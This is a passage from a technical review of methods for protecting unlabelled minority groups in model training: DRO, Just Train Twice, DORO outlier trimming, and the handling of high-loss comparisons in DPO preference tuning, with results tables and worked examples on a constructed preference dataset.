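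The same can happen to a classifier that starts out fair. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size, each with 1,000 newcomers per round, and retrained a classifier every round. One decision rule suited both groups, but the rule that suited one group best was no better than guessing for the other. Under ordinary training, chance fluctuations eventually gave one group a lead. On most runs the other group's accuracy then fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, whereas under robust training it stayed at about 80%. In a separate test where the minority made up only 1% of the data, robust training kept the minority's accuracy at 75%.

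Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that no group shrinks below the share α if each group's risk stays low enough for enough of its users to stay. A group that supplies a smaller share of the newcomers must keep a larger share of its users. Suppose α is 10% and no group keeps more than 90% of its users. A group that supplies 20% of the newcomers must then keep at least 80% of its users, and one that supplies barely more than 10% must keep almost 90%. Robust training helps to meet this condition because it limits every group's risk, but they admit that the condition is hard to verify in practice, since it depends on how users react to errors.

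Later models vary those reactions. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) also lets people leave because the system treats members of their own group unequally, and finds conditions under which the gap between groups keeps growing. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), satisfied users invite their peers, and in *Stay or Stray* (2026), majority and niche users arrive at rates that change with the classifier. How far this applies to preference data depends on who supplies the comparisons. Visitors who vote on a public chatbot site may well stop coming if the chatbots don't suit them, but hired annotators have less reason to leave because they are paid whether or not the finished model suits them.

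### The autocomplete study

To test the method on people, Hashimoto and colleagues built a keyboard that suggests the next word. They trained it on 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted into African-American English and Standard-American English by estimated demographic group. The two dialects differ in vocabulary and phrasing, so suggestions learned mainly from one are less useful for writing the other.

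The experiment compared ten autocomplete keyboards, two for each of five training mixtures in which African-American English made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the tweets. For each mixture, one keyboard's word-pair models were trained to minimise the average loss and the other's were trained with DRO. Neither method used the dialect labels. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then each retyped ten tweets on screen with one of the keyboards. Fifty workers tried each keyboard in each dialect, for a total of 1,000 workers. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing, which was the measure of retention.

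With DRO, the minority's median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Satisfaction and retention for Standard-American English fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the method can help a real minority without using group labels. The groups were the kind it was designed for, because each shares a pattern of language that persists from one tweet to the next.

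However, the researchers assigned each worker to a dialect by giving them tweets to copy, so a worker retyping African-American English may never have written in it. Copying measures whether the suggestions match a given text, which is a large part of what makes autocomplete useful. But somebody writing in their own dialect might care more about some words than others, or might resent suggestions that a copyist would ignore.

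Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated the changes over time, because a live experiment would have cost too much. They fitted curves to the survey results at the five mixtures and used those curves in their model of users leaving and joining. The satisfaction figures seem to come from these curves too, because the median of whole-number ratings can't be 3.7. Nobody returned to use a retrained keyboard, so "retention" in the study is calculated from what people said they would do after about ten minutes with a keyboard.

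It is somewhat unclear what the satisfaction results measure. The survey asked workers how satisfied they were with the suggestions and how happy they were with the task as a whole. According to the appendix, the published results use the answers about the whole task, which could reflect the clumsy on-screen keyboard or the pay, but a figure caption indicates the other question. The survey also included checks for careless answers, such as written questions that a hurried worker would leave blank and a pair of ratings that ought to agree. The researchers instead excluded workers who refused to answer yes or no to the retention question, a rule that would not remove someone who clicked at random. Random answers would probably have made the two methods look more alike, though, so they are unlikely to explain the improvement.

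Another result suggests that loss is an imperfect proxy for user satisfaction. Under DRO, the minority ended up more satisfied than the majority, which is unexpected for a method that aims to lower the highest losses. Hashimoto and colleagues infer from the workers' written comments that people valued a completed slang word more than a completed common one, but the training loss counted every word alike.

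### When the worst-off examples are not a group

The robust risk is always at least as high as the worst group's risk, but it can be much higher. Hashimoto and colleagues expect the two to be close when losses differ much more between groups than within them. In the ideal case, everyone in a group has the same loss, and the examples above the threshold are exactly the worst-off group. The gap can be large when a group with a low average loss has a few very high losses that make up about a fraction α of the data. The method then tries to reduce the highest losses in a group that is already well served on average.

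Both cases occur in the constructed dataset where a tenth of the annotators are in the minority and a tenth click at random. When every item is divisive, the worst tenth of comparisons under the pooled model has an average loss of 1.51, close to the minority's average of 1.39. When a fifth of the items are divisive, the worst tenth averages 1.97 and the minority 0.54, and none of the comparisons in the worst tenth comes from a divisive item.

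Minimising the average loss of that worst tenth makes the model predict 50% for every pair, including the 80 on which the groups agree. If a model predicts anything other than 50% for a pair, one of the two labels has a loss above 0.69. The B labels alone make up 15.6% of the comparisons, so there are always enough badly predicted labels to fill the worst tenth. Its average therefore can't fall below 0.69, and it only gets that low if every prediction is 50%. The chi-squared version with a radius of 9 has the same solution.

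A system that used this model to choose responses would choose at random. On the utility scale used for the same dataset, a minority member would lose an average of 1.1 points per item, compared with 0.44 under the ordinary pooled model, so the method would leave the people it was meant to protect worse off. A larger α doesn't help much, because the CVaR solution stays the same for any α up to about 0.31. The calculation assumes that the model can fit every pair separately and that training continues to the optimum. A real reward model uses the same parameters for all pairs, and its training usually stops earlier, so it would probably lose only part of what it had learned.

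Even when every item is divisive, the robust model predicts only 50%. This lowers the minority's loss from 1.39 to 0.69 and raises the majority's from 0.38 to 0.69, but the model never ranks the minority's favourite first. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, explain why this is a general limit for classifiers. If each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the worst weighting moves weight from correct answers to errors, so the worst-case loss depends only on the number of errors. The model with the fewest errors on average is therefore also the best in the worst case, unless the worst case consists entirely of errors. They also prove that, with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, robust training with the usual smooth losses, which include the Bradley–Terry loss, can lead to the same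 decisions as ordinary training. *Contextures* (2025) similarly argues that reweighting and DRO in general may fail to improve on average-loss training because the resulting models are too alike.

The autocomplete study probably avoided this limit because dialect is visible in the text. After a word that is common only in African-American English, the model can suggest a continuation that suits that dialect without making its suggestions worse elsewhere. The prompt about poached eggs, by contrast, doesn't show whether the annotator prefers short or long replies. An autocomplete model can also list several suggestions at once, whereas a reward model has to rank one reply first.

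Much also depends on α, which is hard to choose because the share of an unlabelled group is usually unknown. Duchi and Namkoong suggest two ways to choose the settings. The first is to sort the data by outcome, split them into five groups and keep the settings that do best on the worst of the five. This has no obvious counterpart for comparisons, whose only outcome is which of two responses won. The second is to tune on a small extra dataset from a group known to be worse served than average, which requires someone to have labelled at least one group. In their simulations, this also helped rare groups quite unlike the extra one.

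Even unreliable group labels would help. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) treat Hashimoto and colleagues' method as the most cautious option, for developers who know nothing about the groups. Developers who have a rough guess at each person's group, and some idea of how often the guess is wrong, need only protect against distributions close to the guessed groups. This excludes most of the odd collections of high-loss examples that the chi-squared ball includes.

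### Noise that resembles a minority

Statisticians have long dealt with bad data by giving less weight to observations that fit poorly. DRO gives them more weight, and Hashimoto and colleagues say that high-loss examples planted by an adversary can easily resemble a minority group. Large-scale noise also makes their bound much looser. They left open whether any method could be both fair to unknown groups and resistant to planted examples.

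Random clickers cause a problem that a tighter bound wouldn't fix. No model can bring a random clicker's expected loss below 0.69, so once everyone else's average loss is lower than that, the clickers are the worst-off group. Even if a developer had perfect labels for the constructed dataset, minimising the largest average loss would again give a model that predicts 50% for every pair if the clickers counted as one of the groups. Besides identifying the groups, the developer would have to decide not to count the clickers' loss, or compare groups by excess prediction loss.

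Because the bound is loose, Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for decisions about loans, crime or admissions. The minorities it implicitly protects may not be the groups known to suffer from discrimination. Zhai and colleagues later took up the open question about outliers, proposing to discard a small fraction of the highest losses before reweighting the rest. But *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) still describes standard DRO, without such a correction, as inherently vulnerable to outliers.

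## Retraining on misclassified examples, and what happens when some labels are wrong

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) identifies the examples with the highest losses at every training step. Just Train Twice (JTT) looks for difficult examples only once. It trains an ordinary model, collects that model's mistakes, and trains a second model that gives those mistakes more weight. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) found that this protected small groups much better than DRO did. Other researchers then compared JTT with simpler methods and studied what happens when some of the collected mistakes are actually examples with wrong labels.

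Most of these experiments date from 2021 and 2022. They classify photographs and short texts with networks far smaller than today's language models, and none of them uses preference comparisons.

### Training twice

JTT has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to minimise the average loss, but stop early.
2. Run it on its own training data and collect the examples it misclassifies. These form the error set.
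3. Make a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second classifier on the new set in the ordinary way.

The second classifier therefore minimises λ times the total loss on the error set plus the total loss on everything else.

Stopping early matters because a large network eventually memorises its training data, leaving no misclassified examples to collect. Before that, it mostly learns easy patterns. In the Waterbirds dataset, bird pictures are pasted onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water, so a network can do well by relying on the background, and it then misclassifies waterbirds on land. JTT worked well on Waterbirds when the first classifier trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and worse when it trained for much less or much more.

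Liu and colleagues used three other datasets with the same kind of misleading pattern. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and contradictions often contain words such as "never". The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic comments, which mention certain demographic groups more often than non-toxic ones do. Each group in these datasets, such as blond men, combines a label with a misleading feature.

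The benchmark is Group DRO, which uses a group label for every training example and minimises the highest of the groups' average losses. Its results show roughly the best that could be expected of a method without group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 75.9% (96.0%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
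| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 60.5% (92.5%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO, with results ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. It lowered average accuracy by about four points.

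JTT and CVaR both give more weight to high-loss examples, but their results differ surprisingly widely. Keeping the error set fixed seems to be part of the reason. When Liu and colleagues recalculated JTT's error set every 10 passes on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, and when they did so every 50, it was 88.6%. Under CVaR, the worst group's share of the highest-loss examples swung between 1% and 10% during training. Liu and colleagues don't have a theory to explain this. One plausible explanation is that a group drops out of the high-loss set as soon as the model improves on it, and the model then loses what it had learned.

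### What the error set contained

Most of the error set did not come from the worst group. Liu and colleagues used the group labels afterwards to check:

| Dataset | Worst group's share of the training data | Its share of the error set | Part of the group that the error set caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
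| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

On Waterbirds, about half of the error set consisted of waterbirds on water, a group that ordinary training already classifies with 96% accuracy. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, probably because waterbirds of any kind are under a quarter of the data and the extra copies made up for that. When Liu and colleagues instead replaced every example in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy hardly changed (86.0%). JTT's gains on Waterbirds therefore came from changing the proportions of the groups, largely regardless of which pictures it copied.

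A low minority share in the error set doesn't by itself rule out success on preference data either. In the constructed dataset where a fifth of the items are divisive, the minority supplies 17% of the high-loss labels, more than the worst group's share in three of these four error sets. The bigger difference is that one rule suits every group in Waterbirds, whereas no single rule can suit two people who disagree about the same pair of responses. A Waterbirds classifier that uses the bird's features is right on any background, so learning from one group's exceptions helps the others.

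The constructed dataset shows what JTT would do in that situation. The pooled model ranks A first on every item, so the error set contains all the B labels. Suppose the second model can fit each item separately. On a divisive item, where A wins 78% of the time, copying the B labels λ times makes B the favourite once λ exceeds 78/22, or about 3.5. On the other items, A wins 86% of the time and the ranking changes once λ exceeds about 6.1. There are three possible outcomes:

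- With λ below 3.5, the model still ranks A first everywhere, and the minority gains nothing.
- With λ between 3.5 and 6.1, it ranks B first on the divisive items only. The minority now gets what it wants, but the majority, eight times as large, loses as much per person as the minority did before.
- With λ above 6.1, it ranks B first even on the items where almost everybody prefers A.

Under ordinary training, the model predicts 90% of the majority's choices and 74% of the minority's. In the middle range, it predicts 74% of the majority's and 90% of the minority's, so worst-group accuracy stays at 74%. The middle range also has little to do with the minority itself. B moves ahead first on the items with the least agreement, and it would do so even if people disagreed only because the responses were hard to tell apart.

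### Labels in the validation data

JTT trains without group labels, but Liu and colleagues used them to choose when to stop training the first classifier and how large to make λ. They picked the settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The two reduced figures are below those for ordinary training in the first table, though ordinary training was tuned with group labels there. CVaR's worst-group accuracy also fell, to 62.0% on Waterbirds and 36.1% on CelebA.

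JTT kept its accuracy with only 119 labelled validation pictures for Waterbirds and 993 for CelebA, though its accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 76.0% when the number of labelled pictures was halved to about 60. But to label even 119 examples, a developer must already know which groups to look for, and with unlabelled preference groups, finding that out is most of the problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the groups in advance may be difficult in practice, and they leave open whether any method can do well with mistaken group definitions or none at all.

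Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested how much of JTT's advantage a cruder method could match. The method samples training examples so that each class appears equally often, for example as many blond people as people with other hair, and needs only class labels. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method on the same four datasets, ran each combination five times and used labelled validation data to choose the best. They averaged worst-group accuracy over the datasets. The last column subtracts the drop in accuracy they report when settings are chosen by average accuracy instead.

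| Method | Group labels in training | Tuned with group labels | Tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class balancing | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Group balancing | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Class balancing did slightly better than JTT and took about half as long to train. JTT beat ordinary training by only 0.6 points, and without group labels in the validation data it did worse. Much of the difference from Liu and colleagues' results comes from better ordinary training, which reached 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 47.2% in theirs, probably because the search over settings was wider. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for choosing between models than for training them. They also question whether these benchmarks measure a real problem, since such simple methods do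 so well.

Class balancing has no useful counterpart for comparisons. The "class" of a comparison is which of the two responses won, so a developer can equalize the classes by swapping the order of the responses in half the pairs, which adds no information about anyone's taste. MultiNLI is the closest case, because its three classes are already equal in size. Class balancing (68.0%) and JTT (67.5%) performed about as well on it as ordinary training (67.6%). Group DRO, which uses group labels, reached 78.0%, so a large improvement was possible when the groups were known.

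### Wrong labels

If an example's label is wrong, a good classifier will disagree with it, so JTT will count the example as an error and add copies of it to the training data. Methods that are given everyone's group have a similar problem. *Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) describes an experiment with three artificial groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples, all following the same rule, with 20% of the labels in the first group flipped. The simple classifier could not memorise the wrong labels, so the first group always had the highest loss. Group DRO therefore trained only on that group and ignored the small, clean one.

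Piratla and colleagues propose training instead on the group whose examples most reduce the average loss across all groups. This lowered the worst group's test loss from 0.35 to 0.25, because wrong labels in one group don't help the model predict the others. But the method would probably also give little weight to a preference minority. If several groups agree and one wants the opposite, training on that group's choices makes predictions for the others worse.

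Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, tried to clean JTT's error set before the second round of training. A network turns each input into a list of numbers just before its final decision, and inputs that it treats alike end up close together. Their method calculates how far each example lies from the average of its labelled class, using the Mahalanobis distance:

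M(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the example's list of numbers, μ is the average for its class, and Σ describes how the class spreads out in each direction. Dividing by the spread makes a given distance count for less in directions where the class varies a lot. The method treats an example as an outlier if a member of the class would have less than a one in a thousand chance of having a distance that large, although the printed formula has this inequality the wrong way round. Misclassified outliers keep their normal weight, and the other misclassified examples get extra weight, as in JTT.

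The tests used MultiNLI and FEVER, where the task is to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The evidence refutes 86% of the FEVER claims that contain a negation word, so a model does badly on negated claims that are true.

| Method | FEVER, average | FEVER, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.8% | 48.6% | 84.9% | 72.0% |
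| JTT | 86.8% | 50.5% | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| JTT without outliers | 87.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% | 77.3% |

On MultiNLI, leaving out the outliers raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points. On FEVER, it did not clearly change worst-group accuracy but recovered some average accuracy. The MultiNLI gain is more impressive than it looks, because MultiNLI had no validation set and Chen and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen on FEVER.

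To see what the filter caught, they read 100 outliers and 100 other examples from each dataset. In FEVER, 24 of the outliers had a wrong label, compared with 1 of the others. In one case, the annotator had marked the claim that a song came out in 1968 as supported, although the evidence gave the year as 1998. In MultiNLI, the counts were 10 and 4. The filter therefore finds wrong labels, but at least three quarters of the outliers they read in each dataset were correctly labelled.

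Almost all the outliers the filter removed came from one class in each dataset: supported claims in FEVER, and pairs in MultiNLI where one sentence follows from the other. Accuracy did not improve for FEVER's worst group, which belongs to the affected class, but it did improve for MultiNLI's worst group, which lost few or no examples. This is what we would expect if the filter sometimes removes examples from the groups the method is meant to help along with the mislabelled ones, though two datasets are too few to establish a rule.

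For preference data, the filter has the same basic limit as loss, because it too uses only the text and the label. It might catch a strange pair of responses, but when the pair is ordinary, it can't distinguish a minority member's label from a careless annotator's.

### Setting aside the highest losses

Zhai and colleagues studied the effect of wrong labels on DRO. They first showed that outliers harm it, using COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. On the original data, both CVaR and chi-squared DRO did worse than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated from one training pass to the next. They then removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. Both methods became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO deteriorated again, while ordinary training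 barely changed.

The flipped labels are certainly wrong, so they are better evidence than the 1,000 removed examples, which may have been errors or may just have come from unusual people. Removing the hardest fifth of the data would also make any method that concentrates on hard examples more stable.

Their remedy, DORO, sets aside a small fraction ε of the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. It assumes that the training data are a mixture of clean data and outliers:

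P_train = (1 − ε)P + εP̃

P is the clean distribution and P̃ can be any distribution at all. Nobody knows which examples are outliers, so DORO considers every way of removing a fraction ε and uses the one that leaves the lowest robust risk:

R_doro = min over P′ of R_dro(P′), where P_train = (1 − ε)P′ + εP̃′

Removing the highest losses lowers the risk most, so for each batch of training examples, the algorithm sorts the losses, ignores the top fraction ε and takes a DRO step on the others. With a batch of 400 pictures, ε = 0.005 and α = 0.2, CVaR-DORO ignores the two pictures with the highest losses and trains on roughly the next 80. The ignored pictures stay in the dataset, and the algorithm can train on them in the next pass if their losses have fallen.

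### What the guarantee covers

Zhai and colleagues prove that the model with the lowest DORO risk does nearly as well on the clean data as a model trained with DRO on that data alone. This holds if ε is at least the true share of outliers and below one half, and if very high losses are rare enough among the clean examples that the average of the loss raised to the power 2k is finite. The shortfall is then at most proportional to ε^(1 − 1/2k) for CVaR, and to ε^(1/2 − 1/2k) for chi-squared DRO, which also needs k > 1. With k = 2 and ε = 0.01, these factors are 0.03 and 0.32, so outliers can do much more damage to the chi-squared version. The theorem applies to the model with the lowest DORO risk, which Zhai and colleagues note is generally difficult to find for neural networks.

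A second theorem limits the loss of every group that makes up at least a share α of the clean data. No group's average loss exceeds the larger of

3 × (the CVaR-DORO risk) and (3σ / α) × √(ε / (1 − ε))

where σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss of any model under consideration. For comparisons, this promises very little. One possible model gives both responses a 50% chance every time, and its loss is always 0.69, so σ is at least 0.69. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the second term is then at least 2.1, three times the loss that the coin-tossing model guarantees to every group. The theorem can only improve on coin-tossing if ε is below about 0.1%.

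A third theorem shows that no method can improve on the first theorem's rates in general, and its proof illustrates the main difficulty. Suppose we must choose between a model with a loss of 10 on 1% of examples and 0 on the rest, and a second model with a loss of 0.5 on every example. If the 1% are genuine, the worst tenth of the clean data has an average loss of 1 under the first model, so we should choose the second. If they are outliers, the first model has a loss of 0 on all the clean data, so we should choose it. The training data are identical in both cases, so any rule we use will choose the wrong model in one of them.

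Zhai and colleagues present DORO as a positive answer to Hashimoto and colleagues' open question about combining fairness with resistance to outliers. Their proof supports a qualified yes, since it shows that the error stays small when outliers are few and losses on clean data are moderate. However, DORO still cannot recognise a rare group whose losses look like those of outliers.

### Accuracy and stability

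The experiments used COMPAS, CelebA (162,770 training pictures) and CivilComments (269,038 comments), with 4, 16 and 16 overlapping groups. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR-DORO | Chi-squared DRO | Chi-squared DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

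DORO scored higher than DRO in all six comparisons, though some of the differences are smaller than the uncertainty. On CelebA, for example, chi-squared DORO leads by 0.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval for its score is ±1.8 points. The clearest gain is for CVaR on CelebA, where average accuracy also rose, from 82.8% to 92.9%.

Training also became steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy between passes fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points for CVaR and from 8.9 to 1.6 for chi-squared DRO. For worst-group accuracy, it fell from 21.5 to 16.8 for CVaR and from 19.1 to 13.0 for chi-squared DRO. Both are still well above the 8.6 of ordinary training, so worst-group accuracy depends heavily on which pass training stops at.

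Zhai and colleagues chose the stopping point with group labels, as Liu and colleagues had done. Without group labels, CVaR-DORO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA dropped from 72.2% to 45.4% when they picked the model with the highest average accuracy, and to 41.3% when they picked the one with the lowest DORO risk. Ordinary training reached 45.8% when they picked the model by average accuracy, so DORO's advantage on this dataset disappeared without group labels for validation. They add that, by a theorem of Hu and colleagues, no rule for choosing models is provably better than average accuracy without assumptions about the groups.

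### When trimming removes the minority

DORO relies on mislabelled examples having higher losses than minority examples. If the order is reversed, it sets the minority aside first. A group that makes up 2% of the data and has all the highest losses would lose half its examples at ε = 0.01 and all of them at ε = 0.02. Choosing an ε above the true share of errors, as the theory suggests, is therefore not enough, because a generous ε also sets aside the examples with the next-highest losses.

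The fractions that worked best set aside a number of examples comparable to the size of the smallest groups or larger. CelebA contains 1,387 blond men, 0.85% of the training data. Setting aside 0.5% of the data removes 814 pictures, and 1% removes 1,628, more than the entire group. In CivilComments, the smallest group has 1,003 comments, and the chosen ε of 0.01 sets aside about 2,690. DORO still helped, so the examples with the highest losses can't all have come from these groups.

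With CVaR-DORO on CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose until ε reached 0.005 and then fell. Zhai and colleagues conjecture from this that about 0.5% of the labels are wrong. Trimming may also have begun to remove too many blond men beyond that point, and the accuracy curve alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

In the constructed preference dataset, the result depends on how often the groups disagree. When every item is divisive, all 2,200 B labels have the same loss. A developer who correctly guesses that 10% of annotators are careless and sets ε to 0.1 would remove 1,000 of these labels at random. About 409 would come from the minority and only 227 from the careless annotators, whose other 500 labels are A and have a low loss. With α = 0.1, a model that predicts 50% for every pair has the lowest DORO risk until ε exceeds about 0.18. By then DORO has removed four fifths of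 the B labels and the model sides with the majority, so no value of ε helps the minority.

When a fifth of the items are divisive, the pooled model's highest losses are on the 1,120 B labels for uncontroversial items. Removing exactly these (ε = 0.112) discards 400 careless clicks and 720 choices in which majority or minority members departed from their usual preference, and it keeps every label that expresses the minority's distinctive taste. Applying CVaR to the remaining labels gives a model that is almost certain of A where the groups agree and gives A a 50.5% chance where they disagree. This is far better than CVaR without trimming, which predicts 50% everywhere, but the minority's favourite still doesn't rank first.

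That success requires an unusually well-chosen ε. At 1%, the highest value used on CelebA and CivilComments, most of the careless clicks remain and predicting 50% everywhere is still optimal. At 15.6%, every B label is gone. Even at 11.2%, the solution that spares the minority has practically the same DORO risk as a model that sets aside every B label on the divisive items and is undecided about 31 uncontroversial items instead. Training that starts from the pooled model would probably reach the better solution, but only because of which losses happen to be highest at the start.

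### Trimming and reweighting in 2025 and 2026

Zhai, who led the work on DORO, was more pessimistic four years later in his doctoral thesis, *Contextures*, where he doubted that reweighting improves on ordinary training. The thesis assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes, and preference groups don't meet even this assumption.

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* extends the combination of trimming and reweighting to models that predict how long patients will live. In these models, the loss for one patient depends on the predictions for others, so an algorithm can't simply sort individual losses and drop the largest. The method instead adjusts two sets of weights in turn. The first set lowers the total loss by giving suspected outliers less weight, and can multiply a patient's weight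 by at most 1/(1 − ε). The second raises the loss by concentrating on the patients the model serves worst, and can multiply a weight from the first set by at most 1/α. When each patient's loss depends only on the prediction for that patient, the method is the same as CVaR-DORO.

Its most relevant advance is choosing the settings without group labels, by minimising the average of the highest losses on validation data. The researchers measured accuracy with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. On METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset, the method's C-index for the worst group in the main linear test was 0.61, compared with 0.57 for chi-squared DRO and 0.50 for a standard model. On a second dataset the figures were 0.63, 0.63 and 0.62, too close to tell the methods apart. The method can therefore help without group labels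 in the validation data, which is an improvement on the CelebA results.

However, the researchers created the outliers themselves, by giving the patients with the highest predicted risk survival times that contradicted the prediction. Such records are likely to have very high losses, so trimming would tend to remove them before the minority. In their simulation, outliers were 2% of the data and the minority was 8%. The method set aside 5%, so it could remove every outlier without removing the whole minority.

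A developer who compares methods by their highest losses can also pick the one that serves the worst group less well. In the same METABRIC test, chi-squared DRO had a slightly lower average over the highest losses than the new method (5.825 against 5.835), but it ranked the worst group's patients less accurately.

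## High-loss comparisons in language model training

Studies since 2025 conflict on what developers should do with the comparisons a language model fits worst during training. Some researchers drop these comparisons, some train on almost nothing else, and some keep them but change how the model learns from them. Most of this work uses open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that already gives more weight to the comparisons a model gets wrong.

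### How DPO weights a comparison

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to tune a language model on comparisons without RLHF's separate reward model. RLHF penalises the language model π for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the same model before preference training, and a constant β sets the size of the penalty. The best model under this penalty multiplies the reference probability of each response y to a prompt x by e^(r(x, y)/β), then divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

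r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. For a chosen response w and a rejected response l, this leaves the implicit reward margin m, and DPO minimises the Bradley–Terry loss of that margin:

m = β log(π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x))

loss = −log σ(m)

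The margin m is positive when training has raised the chosen response's probability by a larger factor than the rejected one's. DPO weights each comparison's contribution to the gradient by βσ(−m). The factor σ(−m) is 0.5 at the start of training, when every margin is zero. It falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and rises to 0.88 at a margin of −2, so pairs that the model ranks against the recorded choice get the most weight.

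This extra weight doesn't protect a minority. In the constructed dataset where every item is divisive, A wins 78% of 10,000 comparisons. When the model predicts 78%, each B label has a weight of 0.78 and each A label a weight of 0.22. The total pull from the 2,200 B labels then cancels the pull from the 7,800 A labels (2,200 × 0.78 = 7,800 × 0.22), and the model stops changing. The weighting is therefore part of how the Bradley–Terry loss reaches the pooled average. Just Train Twice adds copies of the misclassified examples on top of this weighting.

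DPO can turn a modest majority into near-certainty. A predicted win rate of 78% corresponds to a margin of 1.27, so the log ratio of the two responses' probabilities has to change by 1.27/β. With β = 0.1, a model that began equally likely to write A or B would end up about 300,000 times as likely to write A. Training moves the model in that direction but usually stops well before that point.

### Dropping the hardest half

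Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some comparisons are too difficult for a given model and that training on them makes it worse. To check whether difficulty is a stable property of a comparison, they first trained four models, once on each of ten subsets of the data. For each of 300 test pairs, they recorded the step after which the margin stayed above 0.4. The models learned the pairs in much the same order across the 40 runs.

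Checking every training step takes a lot of computation, so they measured difficulty by validation loss instead. They split the dataset in half at random, trained a copy of the model on each half, and calculated each copy's DPO loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged each pair's three losses. Because no copy was trained on the pairs it scored, memorised labels could not lower the losses. A pair's average loss had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the average step at which models learned it.

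The main experiments used Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs, and from a mixture of 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla. All four models did better when trained without the hardest 50% of UltraFeedback or the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs. Sorting the remaining pairs from easiest to hardest made little further difference. Gao and colleagues call this combination of filtering and sorting Selective DPO.

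They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to 805 prompts against GPT-4-Turbo's answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Method, trained on UltraFeedback | Mistral, win rate | Mistral, length-controlled | Llama, win rate | Llama, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| DPO with suspect labels flipped | 13.1% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 19.1% |
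| Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 25.3% | 24.9% |

These gains are large, but their exact size is uncertain. Gao and colleagues took the DPO figures from another paper, and they chose the 50% cut-off from earlier results on the same 805 prompts, though with a different judge. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Llama comparison with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The win rate again rose, from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer answers, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge their method tends to favour. Longer answers would not benefit users who like short replies.

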